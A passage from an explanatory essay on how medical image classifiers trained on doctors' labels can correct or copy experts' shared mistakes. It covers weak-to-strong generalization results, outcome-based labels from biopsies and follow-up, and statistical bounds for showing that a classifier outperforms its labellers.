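- The neighbourhood of an image is the set of images that count as similar to it, for instance all those within a certain distance in a representation.
- The student is robust at an image if it gives the image and all its neighbours the same label. ρ is the share of images at which it is not robust.
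- Expansion measures how well the correctly labelled images connect to the mislabelled ones. Let U be a set of correctly labelled images that some possible student classifies correctly and robustly, and let N(U) be all their neighbours. Expansion with constant c means that, whenever U makes up more than a share q of the correctly labelled images,

P(N(U) | mislabelled) > c × P(U | correctly labelled)

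For example, if c is 0.8 and a set contains half of the correctly labelled images, more than 40% of the mislabelled images have a neighbour in that set.

Theorem 4.1 has two further conditions. The threshold q must be below ¾ × (1 − 2α), and the share of images on which the student either disagrees with the teacher or is not robust must be at most (1 − α + 3cα) / 4. Then

student's true error ≤ d + α × (1 − 3c/2) + ρ × 2α / (1 − 2α)

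Without expansion, the only safe limit is d + α, because the student might repeat all the teacher's mistakes and add a new one wherever the two disagree. Expansion lowers this limit by 1.5 × c × α, because a robust student that correctly classifies most of the well-labelled images must also correctly classify their mislabelled neighbours. The last term is a penalty for images whose neighbours get different answers.

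Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on film reviews, not images. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. The student was a simple classifier that used representations from SentenceBERT, a language model. Two reviews were neighbours if one was a paraphrase of the other. The table gives the highest error rates from five training runs.

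| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels (α) | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with the labels (d) | 12% | 29% |
| Limit on the student's error, according to the theory | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

If the student is robust everywhere, the formula limits its error rate on the negative reviews to 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.848), or about 9%. This is below the teacher's 11%, and a tighter version of the theorem lowers the limit to 5%. The student in fact removed nearly two thirds of the teacher's errors. For the positive reviews, the limit is 0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.497), or about 37%. This is above the teacher's 33%, so the formula doesn't guarantee an improvement, and the student was in fact wrong slightly more often than its teacher.

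The choice of student matters as much as the labels. A classifier that counted words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", match the teacher perfectly and so correct none of the teacher's mistakes. SentenceBERT represents the whole review, which made the teacher's rule harder to copy.

The test covered only two cases, and the researchers could only estimate the expansion by a rough search. But the theorem shows that a medical project would need faint tumours to lie close to obvious ones in the representation. A network may then correct the doctors' mistake. If the faint tumours form their own cluster, c is close to zero, and the network can call the whole cluster healthy without getting any other image wrong. If they lie among images of healthy tissue, robustness makes the mistake worse, because the healthy labels spread to them. Correcting some shared errors, such as the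 failure of standard X-ray grading to account for some knee pain, requires labels that do not come from reading the image.

### Representations learned without labels

A network can acquire a good representation before it is trained on any of the doctors' labels. In pretraining, a team trains the network on a large collection of images for another purpose. The team then either adjusts the whole network to the medical task or freezes it and trains only a small classifier on top. Guan and colleagues, for example, started from a network that could already recognise everyday objects.

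Pretraining doesn't need human labels. *Foundation models for radiology*, a position paper by a network of medical imaging researchers, describes two common methods. In one, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. In the other, contrastive learning, it learns to give nearly the same description to altered versions of an image, such as cropped or recoloured copies. It also learns to give different images different descriptions, according to *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, a 2026 review.

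The collections can be huge because no one has to pay for labels. Meta trained its DINOv2 model on about 142 million everyday images, according to *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* reports that UNI, a medical model, was developed using more than 100 million image patches of tissue from 100,426 microscope slides.

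A representation learned without the experts' labels helps with shared errors mainly because their mistakes cannot affect it. If the team freezes the representation, the mistakes can affect only the small classifier on top, which has far less capacity to memorise exceptions.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining without labels helps with medical images. *Improving Medical Image Classification in Noisy Labels Using Only Self-supervised Pretraining* (2023) describes experiments with tissue images and chest X-rays whose labels the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Networks pretrained this way learned better features and were less affected by the wrong labels. According to *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels* (2024), it was still unclear which form of pretraining helps most.

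Li and Wang used frozen representations throughout, and the figures above for blood cells and skin lesions come from DINOv2. They also tried two other networks on the skin images with 40% look-alike errors. Balanced accuracy was 53.6% with DINOv2, 51.8% with a model pretrained on biomedical images and their captions, and 46.0% with an older network pretrained on labelled everyday photographs. The networks also differ in design, so pretraining alone may not explain the gap.

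Freezing the representation gave only limited protection by itself. On the blood cells, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 82.3% when 40% of the labels were look-alike errors. Adding a penalty that kept the classifier close to its predictions from early in training raised accuracy to 96.3%. The representation therefore contained enough information to overcome most of the wrong labels, but ordinary training did not fully use it.

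Pretraining can also make images neighbours for reasons unrelated to disease. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested 20 models for tissue images and cites earlier work showing that the medical centre an image came from can be identified with high accuracy from such models' representations. Two images may then be close because the same laboratory stained them. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, warns that a pretrained model can carry a bias from one type of camera or scanner into a new task.

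### Strong students with weak teachers

The experiments with spoiled labels used artificial errors. Another approach is to train a stronger model on labels produced by a weaker one. The weaker model's mistakes are systematic, because it always gives the same label to the same image.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday things in 1,000 categories. The teacher, a 2012 network called AlexNet, labelled 40,000 photographs, and the researchers used these labels to train simple classifiers on top of two frozen networks. Both networks had been pretrained with DINO, which uses no labels, so neither had been given the right category for any image. The researchers tested the classifiers on another 10,000 photographs.

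| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, the teacher | 56.6% |
| Smaller student, trained on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% |
| Smaller student, trained on correct labels | 63.7% |
| Larger student, trained on AlexNet's labels | 64.2% |
| Larger student, trained on correct labels | 74.9% |

Both students outperformed their teacher. The usual measure of success is how much of the gap the student closes between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student reaches when trained on correct labels. The larger student closed (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 41.5%, of its gap, and the smaller one closed about 58%. The larger student was more accurate than the smaller one, but AlexNet's mistakes still lowered its accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

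Most of OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) concerns language models, where the results were sometimes stronger. The paper reports that a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. However, the models' pretraining text may have included similar questions. The image experiment avoids this problem and is closer to medical imaging.

AlexNet is nevertheless a poor stand-in for a doctor, because it makes many of its mistakes by having a cruder representation than the student's. A specialist who overlooks a faint tumour may still understand tumours better than any network, and the network's representation may not capture the faint signs either. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models trained on large amounts of human writing may become very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones, and so copy their teachers more closely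 than the students in these experiments did.

### When students copy the mistakes

Burns and colleagues also varied how easy the teacher's errors were to copy. They took a language model's representation of science questions and built teachers that used only some of the numbers in it. The students could use all of the numbers, so they could reproduce any teacher exactly, and they hardly improved on their teachers. When the researchers instead produced equally inaccurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, the students became much more accurate than the labels.

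In a third version, the researchers combined both kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the answers of one easily copied teacher. The students recovered roughly the teacher's accuracy before the flips but did not exceed it. A group of doctors also makes both kinds of error, so this version may be the best guide to what a network learns from their labels when their shared errors are easy to copy.

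A student can remove random errors without having a better representation than its teacher. In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) trained students on the predictions of teachers with the same design. When they had corrupted the teachers' training labels, the students became more accurate than the teachers, and the gain grew with the share of corrupted labels. There was no gain when the labels were uncorrupted.

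In the language experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though their greater capacity might have let them copy systematic errors more faithfully. They still copied some mistakes, and students much stronger than their teachers often improved at first, then got worse as they began to fit the errors.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, connect a student's improvement to how far it departs from its teacher. Under certain conditions, and apart from a small tolerance, they prove that

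student's loss ≤ teacher's loss − disagreement between student and teacher

The loss here is the usual training penalty, but measured against the truth. Disagreement is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, a measure of how much their assigned probabilities differ. A student that matches its teacher perfectly has zero disagreement, so the result does not guarantee it any gain.

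The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The classifiers that the student could become form a region in an abstract space. This region must contain the truth and be convex, which means that a blend of any two classifiers in the region is also in it. The teacher usually lies outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. The lines from that point to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, so the student is closer to the truth than the teacher is. The proof also requires training to measure the difference between student and teacher in the reverse of the usual direction. In tests on language and image data, the student's gain over the teacher closely matched the disagreement between them.

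In the theorem by Lang and colleagues, disagreement with the labels raises the upper limit on the student's error, because some of the disagreement may be new mistakes. Mulgund and Pabbaraju can count all disagreement as improvement only because they assume that the student's representation can express the truth. Nobody can check this assumption for a medical network without knowing the right answers, so a network that disagrees with its labellers may have corrected them or may have a poor representation.

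Another way to limit copying is to remove doubtful labels before training. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a small language model answer each of a set of school mathematics problems ten times, then trained a larger model on the most frequent answers. Training on all of these answers gave an accuracy of 75.2% and closed only 7% of the gap. When the researchers kept only the problems that the small model answered consistently, accuracy rose to 80.3%, which closed almost the entire gap. Stricter filtering eventually did harm because it removed most of the hard problems. The researchers then had the improved larger model answer the discarded problems and added its most consistent answers to the training data, which raised accuracy to 81.5%.

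The medical equivalent would be to keep only the images on which several doctors agree. This works if the doctors' errors are mostly random, but it can make the labels less accurate if the doctors share the same errors. In the example of the faint tumours, a single doctor's labels are wrong 70% of the time, but the labels on which two doctors agree are wrong 84% of the time.

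## Learning from biopsies and patient outcomes

Tissue samples can provide the right labels for faint tumours that doctors all overlook, while adding more doctors or more images will not. If a biopsy finds cancer, the scan is labelled diseased in the training set, even if every doctor who read it called it healthy.

When a network is trained on outcome labels, its output for a group of similar images approaches the share of those patients who have the disease, rather than the share that doctors call diseased.

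In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans that every doctor calls healthy, 20 are from patients who have cancer. A fine texture that no doctor has noticed appears in 100 of the scans, including 12 of the cancers. If the labels come from doctors, all 1,000 scans are labelled healthy, and responding to the texture does not reduce the network's training error. If the labels come from biopsies of all 1,000 patients, 12% of the scans with the texture are labelled as cancer, compared with 0.9% of the others. Training then raises the network's cancer score for scans with the texture, even though nobody knows that the texture matters.

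When the labels come from biopsies or patient outcomes, the experts' knowledge no longer limits the network's accuracy, but the information in the images still does. Training also rewards the network for using features that predict the label but aren't signs of disease, such as a mark left by a particular hospital's scanner.

*Computational pathology definitions, best practices, and recommendations for regulatory guidance* (Abels, Pantanowitz and colleagues, 2019) lists several sources of labels, including patient outcomes, pathology reports and molecular tests. Some of these still involve an expert's judgement. A pathologist usually decides what a biopsy shows by looking at the tissue through a microscope. That finding is an outcome label for a network that classifies scans, but it is an expert's opinion of the image for a network that classifies pictures of the same tissue.

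### Unseen cues and better weighting

A network trained on outcomes can beat experts by using a cue they don't use, or by weighing familiar signs better. Goldberg's formula for a judge's accuracy helps to separate the two. Imitating a judge improves only consistency (Rs), whereas training on outcomes can also improve the match between the judge's weights and the best possible ones (G). A new cue adds information, which raises the accuracy that the best weighting could reach (Re).

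Abels and colleagues distinguish features that nobody has discovered from features beyond human vision. They also give an example of a third kind, which pathologists can see but may not use in a diagnosis. Networks can extract information about the grade of an early breast cancer from the tissue around it, and pathologists already know that tumours change this tissue.

### Age, sex and heart attacks from retinal photographs

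The strongest evidence for an unknown cue comes from a task that eye doctors had no reason to attempt. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 people. About a sixth came from UK Biobank, a British health study, and the rest from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The labels were facts about each person, such as age, sex and blood pressure. The table gives the results for 12,026 other UK Biobank participants. The baseline for age, blood pressure and body mass index is the error from guessing the average value for every person.

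| Predicted from the photograph | Network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Age (average error) | 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Sex (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoker (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Systolic blood pressure (average error) | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Body mass index (average error) | 3.29 | 3.62 |

The results for age and sex were about as good in 999 EyePACS patients. Body mass index was barely better than a guess.

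No doctors took the same test, but Poplin and colleagues note that nobody had previously thought these factors were present or measurable in retinal images. Doctors knew of no signs of sex to look for, so better weighting of familiar signs can't easily explain the model's AUC of 0.97 for sex. The result suggests that the model used a cue experts didn't know about. People might still be able to see the cue once they know where to look, and later researchers tested this.

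The evidence on heart disease is weaker. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years of the photograph. Among 11,835 people in the test group with no earlier cardiac event, 105 had one in that time. The network's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a European risk calculator, and 0.66 for age alone. Adding the network to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72. The photograph evidently contains much of the same information as SCORE, perhaps because it reveals age and blood pressure, but the experiment did not show that it adds any more. The estimates were also imprecise because there were so few events.

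*Replacing the Framingham-based equation for prediction of cardiovascular disease risk* (2022) reports a larger benefit. Its network was up to 12% more accurate than a standard risk score at predicting cardiovascular events over five years. However, the network received each person's age, ethnicity and sex as well as the images, and the researchers concluded that it used both.

### Knee pain that X-ray grades miss

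Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis on X-rays using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s. *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* (Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) calls the link between X-ray signs of osteoarthritis and knee pain weak, and suggests that earlier analyses may have left out the most informative features. Patients from minority and low-income groups report more pain than others with the same grade. According to Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), this led some people to wonder whether factors outside the knee, such as stress, made the pain worse.

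A team that included the Stanford computer scientist Jure Leskovec investigated by training a network to predict, from the X-ray, how much pain patients reported on a questionnaire. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* gives the size of the study: 2,877 patients for training and 1,295 for testing, with 36,369 observations in all. The team then fitted an equation of this form:

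pain = a + b × group + c × severity

Here "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, so b is the racial gap in pain that remains between patients with the same measured knee severity. Radiologists' grades of severity accounted for 9% of the gap, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the grades would leave 9.1 points unexplained and the network's predictions 5.7. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education.

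Almost 20% of the patients were Black, and networks trained on this diverse group predicted pain more accurately and reduced the gap more than networks trained without minority patients. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles out this study, by Pierson and colleagues, because they built the network specifically to remedy a health disparity.

Leskovec argues that a network given only X-rays could not predict pain unless "the pain is in the knee". But an X-ray can also reveal things about the patient, such as body size, that are linked to pain for other reasons. Other networks can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, and a network that did so would reduce b without detecting anything wrong with the knee. One way to test for this is to check whether the predictions track pain among patients of the same race.

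The study also compared the network with a grading scale, not with radiologists trying to predict pain. The network may have found signs that radiologists don't know, or it may have weighted familiar signs in a way that predicts pain better than the scale does. During training it also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded, so it had many familiar signs to combine. The study shows that X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade leaves out, but it doesn't show whether radiologists could see it.

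### Two generations of mammography software

Breast screening has used both kinds of training. Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs, which mark suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist, appeared in the 1990s. McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues note in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* that these programs showed early promise but failed to improve radiologists' performance in practice. The Harvard radiologist Constance Lehman told TRT World that they failed because developers had trained them to find what radiologists can see, whereas newer systems learn from the actual results of thousands of mammograms.

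The newer systems also learn their own features from the images and often have far more data, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement. But screening records show how much information radiologists' opinions leave out. McKinney and colleagues tested their system on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. At least two radiologists had read each mammogram. Cancer was later diagnosed in 0.55% of the women they judged normal and 22.8% of those they recalled for further tests. These figures imply that the radiologists had not recalled about a third of the women with cancer, so labels based on their decisions would have marked those women's mammograms as healthy.

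McKinney and colleagues counted a mammogram as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer within the follow-up period, and as negative if the woman had a later screening that found no cancer. Their system averaged the scores of three networks, one examining individual lesions, one each breast and one the whole case. The team compared the system's predictions with the decisions radiologists had made in practice in Britain and at one American hospital.

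| Compared with | Change in specificity | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| First British radiologist to read the mammogram | +1.2 points | +2.7 points |
| American radiologists | +5.7 points | +9.4 points |
| American radiologists, with the system trained only on British data | +3.5 points | +8.1 points |

The British gain in sensitivity could have been due to chance. The system was no better than the second British radiologist or the joint decision, but any shortfall was within the 5-point margin the team had set. In a separate test on 465 American mammograms, the system had an AUC of 0.740, while six radiologists averaged 0.625. The radiologists could consult earlier mammograms and the patient's history, where available, while the system had only the latest mammogram and the patient's age.

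McKinney and colleagues found no clear pattern in the cases where the system and the radiologists disagreed. They show one cancer that the system caught and all six radiologists missed. It was a small, irregular mass with tiny calcium deposits, both signs that radiologists routinely look for. All six caught another cancer, a dense mass, that the system missed. A single example proves little, but better detection and weighting of ordinary signs would be enough to explain the gain, without any cue that people can't see.

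Lehman, who also runs a company called Clairity, has since made the stronger claim that a network estimating a woman's future risk of breast cancer detects signals "invisible to the human eye". RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores over Time* (2026) describes a study of 54,014 women, of whom 817 developed breast cancer. In the women who developed cancer, the network's median score rose from 2.1, five to six years before the final mammogram, to 6.6 at that mammogram. In the other women, it stayed between 1.8 and 2.2. The rise suggests that mammograms change years before a diagnosis, but the study did not compare the network with radiologists looking for the same changes.

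### Prostate MRI in 14 countries and beyond

A large study published in October 2026 tested a network for detecting prostate cancer of Gleason grade group 2 or higher on MRI scans. Pathologists assign the grade from the appearance of the tissue.

An earlier version of the system had outperformed individual radiologists. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* gives its AUC as 0.91, against 0.86 for the pooled radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* adds that the system had not been shown to match the readings radiologists made in routine care, where they could draw on a multidisciplinary team.

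*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to train a network on 18,371 examinations from 26 cities in 14 countries and test it on men from three clinical trials in 20 other cities. The reference standard was the biopsy result where one existed, and otherwise the agreed opinion of at least two expert radiologists.

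The table combines figures from the plan with results from *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) and *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026). Agreement is the share of men for whom the network's or a radiologist's answer matched the reference standard.

| Trial | Men tested | No biopsy or follow-up | Network's AUC | Network's agreement | Radiologists' estimated agreement |
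|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME (men referred for diagnosis) | 476 | 33% | 0.86 | 83.0% | 67.5% |
| STHLM3-MRI (screening) | 1,108 | 67% | 0.89 | 87.9% | 74.6% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM (screening) | 390 | 59% | 0.84 | 87.7% | 73.0% |

The network appears to be well ahead, but Saha and colleagues estimated the radiologists' figures from an earlier experiment, in which 62 radiologists read 400 scans, and not from these men. At the usual cut-off, those radiologists agreed with the reference standard on 89.5% of the men with significant cancer and 58.1% of the others. The team expected 30% of the men in PRIME to have such cancer, so the estimated agreement for that trial is 0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1%, or 67.5%.

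The choice of cut-off also favoured the network. The radiologists' usual cut-off catches most cancers but also produces many false alarms, which lower agreement because most men don't have significant cancer. The network's cut-off maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Saha and colleagues simulated the effect of this choice for 1,000 men, 30% of them with cancer. With a cut-off chosen the network's way, a mediocre classifier with an AUC of 0.75 reached 70.0% agreement, already above the radiologists' 67.5%. With the cut-off set to match the radiologists' specificity, even a nearly perfect classifier with an AUC of 0.99 reached only 69.9%.

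The researchers aimed to show that the network could stand in for an average radiologist, and they describe its performance as comparable to standard care. The trade-off between finding cancers and avoiding unnecessary biopsies varied between studies. Hall reports that at one cut-off the network found over 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists in STHLM3-MRI, but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, it found a similar number of significant cancers with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. Yesil adds that the AUC fell from 0.88 on the best images to 0.78 on poor ones.

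The study did not show that its system outperformed experts, so it provides no evidence that the system used a cue they miss. Inconsistency among radiologists could explain much of the earlier system's lead over them. In the experiment with 400 scans, two radiologists reading the same scan made the same decision only 73.4% of the time. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* describes another network that was about as accurate as radiologists' standard scoring system but more consistent from case to case.

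### Patients who never have a biopsy

Doctors normally order a biopsy only when something looks suspicious, so the outcome label still depends partly on the opinion it was supposed to replace. Suppose 100 men have prostate cancer and radiologists notice something on the scans of 80. Those 80 have biopsies, and the other 20 are recorded as healthy. The radiologists' sensitivity is really 80%, but it comes out as 100% when calculated from these records. If a network flags 15 of the 20 missed cancers, those 15 correct detections count as false alarms.

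The same records also harm training, because they teach the network that scans radiologists wrongly cleared are healthy. A team may believe it is training on biopsy results when many of its negative labels are radiologists' opinions.

This problem led Saha and colleagues to abandon the usual test of whether a network is more accurate than radiologists. They expected the radiologists' measured sensitivity in the three trials to be close to 100%, because almost nobody had checked the negative scans. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* made the more common assumption that men with a negative scan and no biopsy were healthy. Its network had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.95 for radiologists. Most of the unchecked men had a blood test result that suggested cancer was unlikely, but any cancers among them would bias the comparison in the radiologists' favour.

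Leaving out everyone without a biopsy distorts the results in a different way. In *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, all 959 men had a biopsy, and 86.5% had significant cancer. The radiologists' specificity was only 20.9%, probably because suspicious-looking scans were the reason most of the healthy men in the study had a biopsy. This figure is a poor guide to how often radiologists raise a false alarm among healthy men in general.

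Statistical corrections can help account for the total number of missed cancers. For their secondary analyses, Saha and colleagues assumed that about 3% of men with an unchecked negative scan had significant cancer, then adjusted this probability for each man's age and blood test. They used these probabilities to fill in the missing diagnoses at random 100 times and averaged the resulting AUCs. In STHLM3-MRI, where 765 men had no biopsy, 3% would be about 23 missed cancers. But the correction does not use the scans, so it can't identify which men had cancer or measure whether a network detected them.

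### Cancers that follow-up misses

Following patients over time makes the labels less dependent on a radiologist's first opinion. A cancer that the radiologist missed may later cause symptoms or show up at the next screening. McKinney and colleagues criticise earlier mammography studies for following women for no more than 12 months, because subtle cancers may not be found until the next screening, which in Britain is three years later. They therefore followed British women for 39 months and American women for 27.

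In the test with six radiologists, 113 of the women were diagnosed with cancer within 27 months, but only 56 of them within a year. A study that followed the women for only a year could easily have labelled the other 57 as healthy.

Longer follow-up may pick up cancers that started growing after the mammogram, which neither a radiologist nor a network could have found. Counting these cancers lowers the measured sensitivity of both, and in training it attaches positive labels to images with no sign of cancer. Patients also drop out. McKinney and colleagues had to exclude 19% of the British test cases because the follow-up was too short, and women who stop attending screening may differ from those who continue.

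### Records that reflect access to care

Medical records include a disease only if the patient got the appointment, scan or test that revealed it. HealthDay's *Pre-Prostate Biopsy MRI Use Increased From 2017 to 2026* (2026) describes an analysis of 505,206 prostate biopsies in which White patients were more likely than Black patients to have had an MRI first, with 36% higher odds among men having their first biopsy. A training set that pairs MRI scans with biopsy results would therefore contain too few Black patients, even if every biopsy result was correct.

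Unequal access to care can also distort the label. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a study of an algorithm for allocating health resources. The study found that using health costs to measure need may disadvantage Black patients. People who struggle to get care may have low health costs because they go untreated, and a network trained on costs would learn to rate them as healthy.

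The same could happen with knees. Stanford HAI reports that patients from underserved groups often don't qualify for knee replacements and more often receive opioid painkillers instead. If a team used surgery as the label for severe arthritis, it would record many of these patients' knees as healthier than they are. Asking patients about their pain avoids this problem, because they can answer whether or not they have been treated.

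## How to show that a classifier is better than its labellers

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of images in a yes-or-no task and each expert is right on 90%. The errors of the classifier and the experts are all independent. A research team that knows none of this tests the classifier on 1,000 new images, using one expert's labels as the reference standard.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
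| Classifier right | 855 | 95 |
| Classifier wrong | 45 | 5 |

There are only two possible answers, so the classifier and the expert agree when both are right and when both are wrong. They agree on 860 images, so the team reports an accuracy of 86%. That is lower than the expert's true accuracy, even though the classifier is better. In 95 of the 140 images counted as the classifier's mistakes, the classifier was right and the expert was wrong. Even a perfect classifier would score only 90% on this test.

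The test is circular because the experts whom the classifier might outperform decide which answers are correct. But if each expert is right on 90% of the images, a second expert taking the same test would agree with the first on only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. The classifier's 86% should be compared with this 82%, not with 90% or 100%. When errors are independent, mistakes in the reference standard lower everyone's score, but the more accurate reader still scores higher.

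### A ceiling for the experts and a floor for the classifier

Xu and colleagues use agreement figures like these to set limits on accuracies that nobody can measure directly. They calculate the highest accuracy the average expert could have and the lowest the classifier could have. If the classifier's lowest possible accuracy is above the average expert's highest, the classifier is better than the average expert.

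How often the experts agree with each other sets an upper limit on their accuracy. Two experts always agree when both are right. The probability that both are right is the product of their accuracies if their errors are independent, and higher if they tend to be right on the same images. So if both have accuracy a, they agree on at least a² of the images, and a is at most the square root of their agreement rate. For an agreement rate of 82%, that limit is 90.6%, just above their true accuracy of 90%.

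With several experts, the method averages the agreement over all pairs. It includes each expert paired with themselves, which always counts as full agreement. Five experts make 5 such pairs and 20 real ones (counting both orders), which gives

ceiling = √((5 × 1 + 20 × 0.82) / 25) = √0.856 ≈ 0.925

The self-pairs raise the ceiling but keep it valid when some experts are better than others. Xu and colleagues also use a tighter ceiling without self-pairs, which is 0.906 here. This version is an approximation that improves with the number of experts.

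The floor is the classifier's agreement with the experts' majority vote. When the majority is right, agreeing with it means being right. When the majority is wrong, agreeing with it means being wrong. As long as the classifier is right about those images more often than it repeats the mistake, the agreement figure understates its accuracy. A majority of five such experts is right 99.1% of the time, so

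floor = 0.95 × 0.991 + 0.05 × 0.009 ≈ 0.942

Since 0.942 is above 0.925, the team can conclude, without knowing the correct answer for any image, that the classifier beats the average expert. The result depends on the number of experts.

| Experts | Ceiling on average expert's accuracy | True accuracy of the majority | Floor on classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 90.0% | 0.860 |
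| 3 | 0.938 | 97.2% | 0.925 |
| 5 | 0.925 | 99.1% | 0.942 |
| 7 | 0.920 | 99.7% | 0.948 |

With three experts, the floor is below the ceiling and the team can conclude nothing, although the classifier is just as good.

A majority vote of the five experts is still more accurate than the classifier (99.1% of images against 95%), so the vote is the better choice when five experts can read every image.

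The calculation also assumes that the agreement rates are known exactly. Using the paper's formula for limited samples, the team would need about 15,000 images, each read by all five experts, to be 95% confident in the conclusion. With the tighter ceiling, it would need a little over 3,000.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to two language tasks. In the first, five people had judged whether one sentence followed from another, for each of 10,000 test pairs. The best model agreed with their majority on 91.9% of the pairs, above a ceiling of 90.4%, and the confidence that it beat the average person was over 99.9%. In the second, three people had judged whether each of 1,821 passages was positive or negative. The best model agreed with their majority on 97.1% of the passages, above a ceiling of 96.0%, but the confidence was only 62% because the test was much smaller.

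### Two assumptions, and how copied mistakes break one

The ceiling assumes that when one expert is right about an image, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. This can be false when experts have complementary specialities. The two doctors in the earlier example were each right on 80% of images in their own speciality and 10% of the others. On an even mixture, each would be right on 45% of images, but both would be right on only 8%, whereas the assumption requires at least 20%.

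The floor assumes that, on the images the panel gets wrong, the classifier gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. In a yes-or-no task, the classifier must be right on more than half of those images.

Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions with 100 computer-generated pictures for each of two tasks, in which ten online workers named the most common colour or shape, and found that both held. The workers were right about the shape 54.2% of the time, and 58.6% of the time when another worker was right. When the workers' pooled answer was wrong, the weaker of two classifiers was right about the shape 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%. But the classifiers had learned to detect and count objects in other generated pictures, so they had little opportunity to learn the workers' mistakes, whereas a network trained on experts' labels could easily learn the experts'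 mistakes.

Suppose one scan in eight shows a faint tumour, which each expert recognises 20% of the time, and the experts read all other scans correctly. Their average accuracy is 90%. A network trained on their labels learns to label every scan with a faint tumour as healthy and reads the rest correctly, so its accuracy is 87.5%. The table compares the network with a perfect classifier and with another expert of the same kind who is not on the panel.

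| | True accuracy | Agreement with one expert | Agreement with majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| Another expert | 90% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Network that copies the shared error | 87.5% | 97.5% | 99.3% |

Ranking the three by agreement puts them in exactly the wrong order. Xu and colleagues' method would give an upper bound of 0.984 for the experts and a lower bound of 0.993 for the copying network, so anyone using it would wrongly conclude that the network beats the average expert. Adding experts to the panel would make this worse.

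Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check the assumptions. If a team obtained biopsies for 100 random scans in this example, it would find that the panel was wrong on about 12 and that the network had repeated every mistake. In the earlier example with independent errors, 100 images would contain only about one panel mistake. That is too few to test the assumption, but mistakes that rare could raise the floor by less than one percentage point.

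### Adjudicated labels for diabetic retinopathy

Adjudication usually improves on a vote because one specialist can point out a small haemorrhage that the others overlooked. In Krause and colleagues' study, the majority vote of three specialists missed 11.9% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy that they later agreed on. If the vote had been the reference standard, any of those cases that a classifier caught would have counted as a false alarm.

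Krause and colleagues note that researchers usually accept adjudication to full consensus as the best reference standard, but that few had examined how much the choice of method matters. Their own network performed only about as well as individual American eye doctors.

An earlier network from some of the same researchers had seemed to perform better. According to Guan and colleagues, Gulshan and others reported in 2016 that this network detected moderate or worse retinopathy with a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4%. That team had not adjudicated its test labels. Guan and colleagues rebuilt the network and tested it on adjudicated labels. At a sensitivity of 97%, its specificity was 63.1% when they trained it on yes-or-no labels, as in the original study, and 79.6% when they trained it on all five grades. Among 1,000 people without referable disease, false alarms would rise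 from 66 at the originally reported specificity to 369 with yes-or-no training, or 204 with five-grade training.

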